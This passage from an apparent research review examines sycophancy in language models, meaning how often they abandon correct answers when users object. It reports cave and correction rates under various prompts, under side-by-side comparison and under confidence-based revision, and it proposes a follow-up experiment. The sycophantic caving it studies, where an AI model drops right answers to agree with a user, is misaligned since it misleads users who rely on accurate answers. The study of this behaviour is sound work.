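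The prompts also reduced accuracy when nobody was disagreeing with the models. The reflective prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9% on MMLU and from 62.4% to 37.2% on TriviaQA. The assertive prompt lowered Llama's accuracy less, but it cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 67.9% to 52.4%. Neither prompt lowered either model's accuracy by more than two points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so the models probably hadn't lost knowledge. Some of the drops may come from replies in a format that the scoring didn't accept.

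Shapira and colleagues then tested four newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They compared how often a model adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often it adopted one from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was right and the model's first answer wrong in half of the cases, and the reverse was true in the other half.

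Without either system prompt, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus therefore looks much better in a test that measures only resistance to the user, but it also ignored most suggestions from trustworthy sources. Sonnet's 98% isn't ideal either, because it includes nearly all of the false suggestions from those sources.

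When the researchers added the system prompts, the models adopted fewer answers from trustworthy sources as well as from users. The two declines correlated at 0.87. This is direct evidence that a prompt can have the same side effect as training, although a correlation doesn't show how large either decline was. The models also had to reply with only an option's letter. Lee's results suggest this could have hidden corrections that a longer reply would have produced.

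Telling a model that the user won't see its answer is unlikely to stop it from caving to the user. In another test, Shapira and colleagues told models that their score depended only on correctness. They also told them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases.

A prompt can also set out how to reason about a suggestion. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) used ten worked examples for questions that contained an assumption by the user. Each example went through five steps:

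1. Identify what the user's assumption suggests.
2. Consider what the answer would be under the opposite assumption.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. State the answer that would follow if the user had assumed nothing.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

The study reports that this significantly reduced agreement with the user's assumptions. The method gives the model both instructions and room to reason, so either could be responsible. It deals with assumptions in the original question, not objections to an answer the model has already given, and the questions came from a set of debatable topics. Tests on questions with known answers would still be needed to show whether the model corrects its answers when it should.

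Even the position of an instruction can matter. Gupta and colleagues told models to reply with only a letter, and moved that instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this raised the cave rate of Qwen2.5-3B by 19.0 points and lowered that of Qwen3-4B by 7.8 points. The wording also changed slightly, and 36 questions is a small sample, but the result suggests that a prompt tuned on one model may not work on another.

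### Asking the model to compare two answers

A user can also dispute an answer without objecting to it in the conversation. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. They showed one model the other's answer and reasoning, either as the user's rebuttal or next to its own answer with a request to choose the more accurate one. Whenever the model's own answer was wrong, the competing answer was right.

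Seven of the eight models adopted the competing answer less often with the side-by-side request than after a rebuttal. GPT-4.1 abandoned 13.4% of its right answers, compared with 23.5% after a rebuttal, and Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 43.4%, compared with 80.3%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which abandoned 35.7%, up from 26.8% after a rebuttal.

The models also corrected fewer mistakes when they compared the answers. The table shows the average results for all eight models and the break-even accuracy from Lee's rule.

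| How the model received the competing answer | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 60% |
| Formal request to assess the answer, no reasoning | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |

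The side-by-side request reduced caving by 14 points and corrections by 11. About half of the models' first answers in this experiment were right, so the net benefit was small. It would be larger for a more accurate model. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that it sees a wrong argument against every right answer and a right argument against every wrong one. At the rates in this experiment, its accuracy would still fall by 14 points in the side-by-side format, compared with 23 points after a rebuttal.

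The wording of the user's message made an even larger difference. "The answer should be C" persuaded the model far more than a full page of reasoning, although it gave no reason to change. The formal message contained no reasoning either, but it asked the model to assess the answer and consider its earlier analysis. It had the lowest cave rate in the table.

The quality of an argument's reasoning did have some effect. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning in 319 pairs of answers on a 25-point scale. When the challenged model changed its answer, the rebuttal's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher on average than the original's. When it kept its answer, the original's scored 2.6 points higher. The scores varied widely within both groups, so quality was one influence among several.

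Kim and Khashabi recommend opening a new chat and asking the model to evaluate the two answers side by side. This is better for a user who doesn't know which answer is right. If the user already knows that the model is wrong, a plain assertion is more likely to change its answer.

### Revising only doubtful answers

Another approach is to use the model's stated confidence to choose which answers it reconsiders. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt that showed a model its answer and confidence, without any user disputing the answer. The prompt told the model to revise the answer if its confidence was below 50% and to repeat it otherwise.

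Lee's rule shows why this could work. Revising the answers below 50% confidence helps if their accuracy is below the break-even point for that group. If the model is well calibrated, fewer than half of these answers are right, so revision helps whenever the correction rate within the group is at least as high as the cave rate.

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B was not well calibrated. With the prompt, its accuracy fell slightly, from 28.3% to 28.0% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and from 41.0% to 40.5% on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the model replacing right answers because it had low confidence in them. Overconfidence may also have limited the prompt's effect. If the model's ECE of 0.631 on HotpotQA was all overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 92%, so the instruction to revise would seldom have applied.

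Li and colleagues also trained a version of the model to state better-calibrated confidence. With the same prompt, its accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA gain is about 13 questions out of 817. Better calibration seems to make the prompt safer, but the benefit was small.

Lee's experiment suggests that the confidence signal has to be very good. Lee steered Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answer only where a predictor judged it right. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.81, better than most stated confidence, but the steering raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. A perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9 points.

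### Whether lower confidence makes caving more likely

A prompt that makes a model less overconfident could also make it easier to talk out of a right answer. Models abandon uncertain answers more readily, but that finding compares answers to different questions. No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether using a prompt to lower a model's stated confidence on the same question makes it more likely to abandon its answer.

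Bayes' rule gives one reason to expect a cautious prompt to cause more caving. An objection as reliable as advice that is right 65% of the time should change a model's answer if the model is 60% confident, but not if it is 80% confident. If a cautious prompt lowers the confidence that the model acts on, the model should give up more of its answers, both right and wrong. If the prompt changes only the number or phrase the model uses to state its confidence, its response to pushback might stay the same.

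The wording of an answer could also affect whether the model caves. An answer such as "Paris, I think" remains in the conversation when the user objects, and conceding may follow more naturally from a hedge than from a flat statement. Alternatively, a model that has already acknowledged its doubt might have less reason to overreact. The prompts from Shapira and colleagues mentioned uncertainty and still reduced caving, but they also told the model not to agree too readily, so the results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

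A suitable experiment would combine several first-turn prompts with several follow-ups. The prompts could be a plain question, an instruction to give low confidence, tentative example answers, and examples that hedge only doubtful answers. The follow-ups could be a neutral request to review the answer, a bare objection, a flawed argument for a wrong answer, and sound evidence for the right one. The neutral request would show how many answers change when the user hasn't disagreed. Researchers could also attribute the same opinion to a third party, as Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) did in *BASIL*, to separate the user's influence from the opinion's.

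The prompts might change the model's first answers as well as its confidence. One part of the experiment should therefore insert the same first answers into every conversation and vary only the hedge. Another part should let the model write its own first answers, as it would in normal use. Both parts should allow the model a full reply, and the researchers should report the cave rate, the correction rate and the accuracy of the first answers.

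Such a test needs more questions than many of the studies above used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the cave rate from 15% to 20%, researchers would need about 900 initially correct answers in each condition if the conditions used different questions. A model with 70% accuracy would need about 1,300 questions per condition to produce that many. Using the same questions in every condition would usually reduce the number needed.
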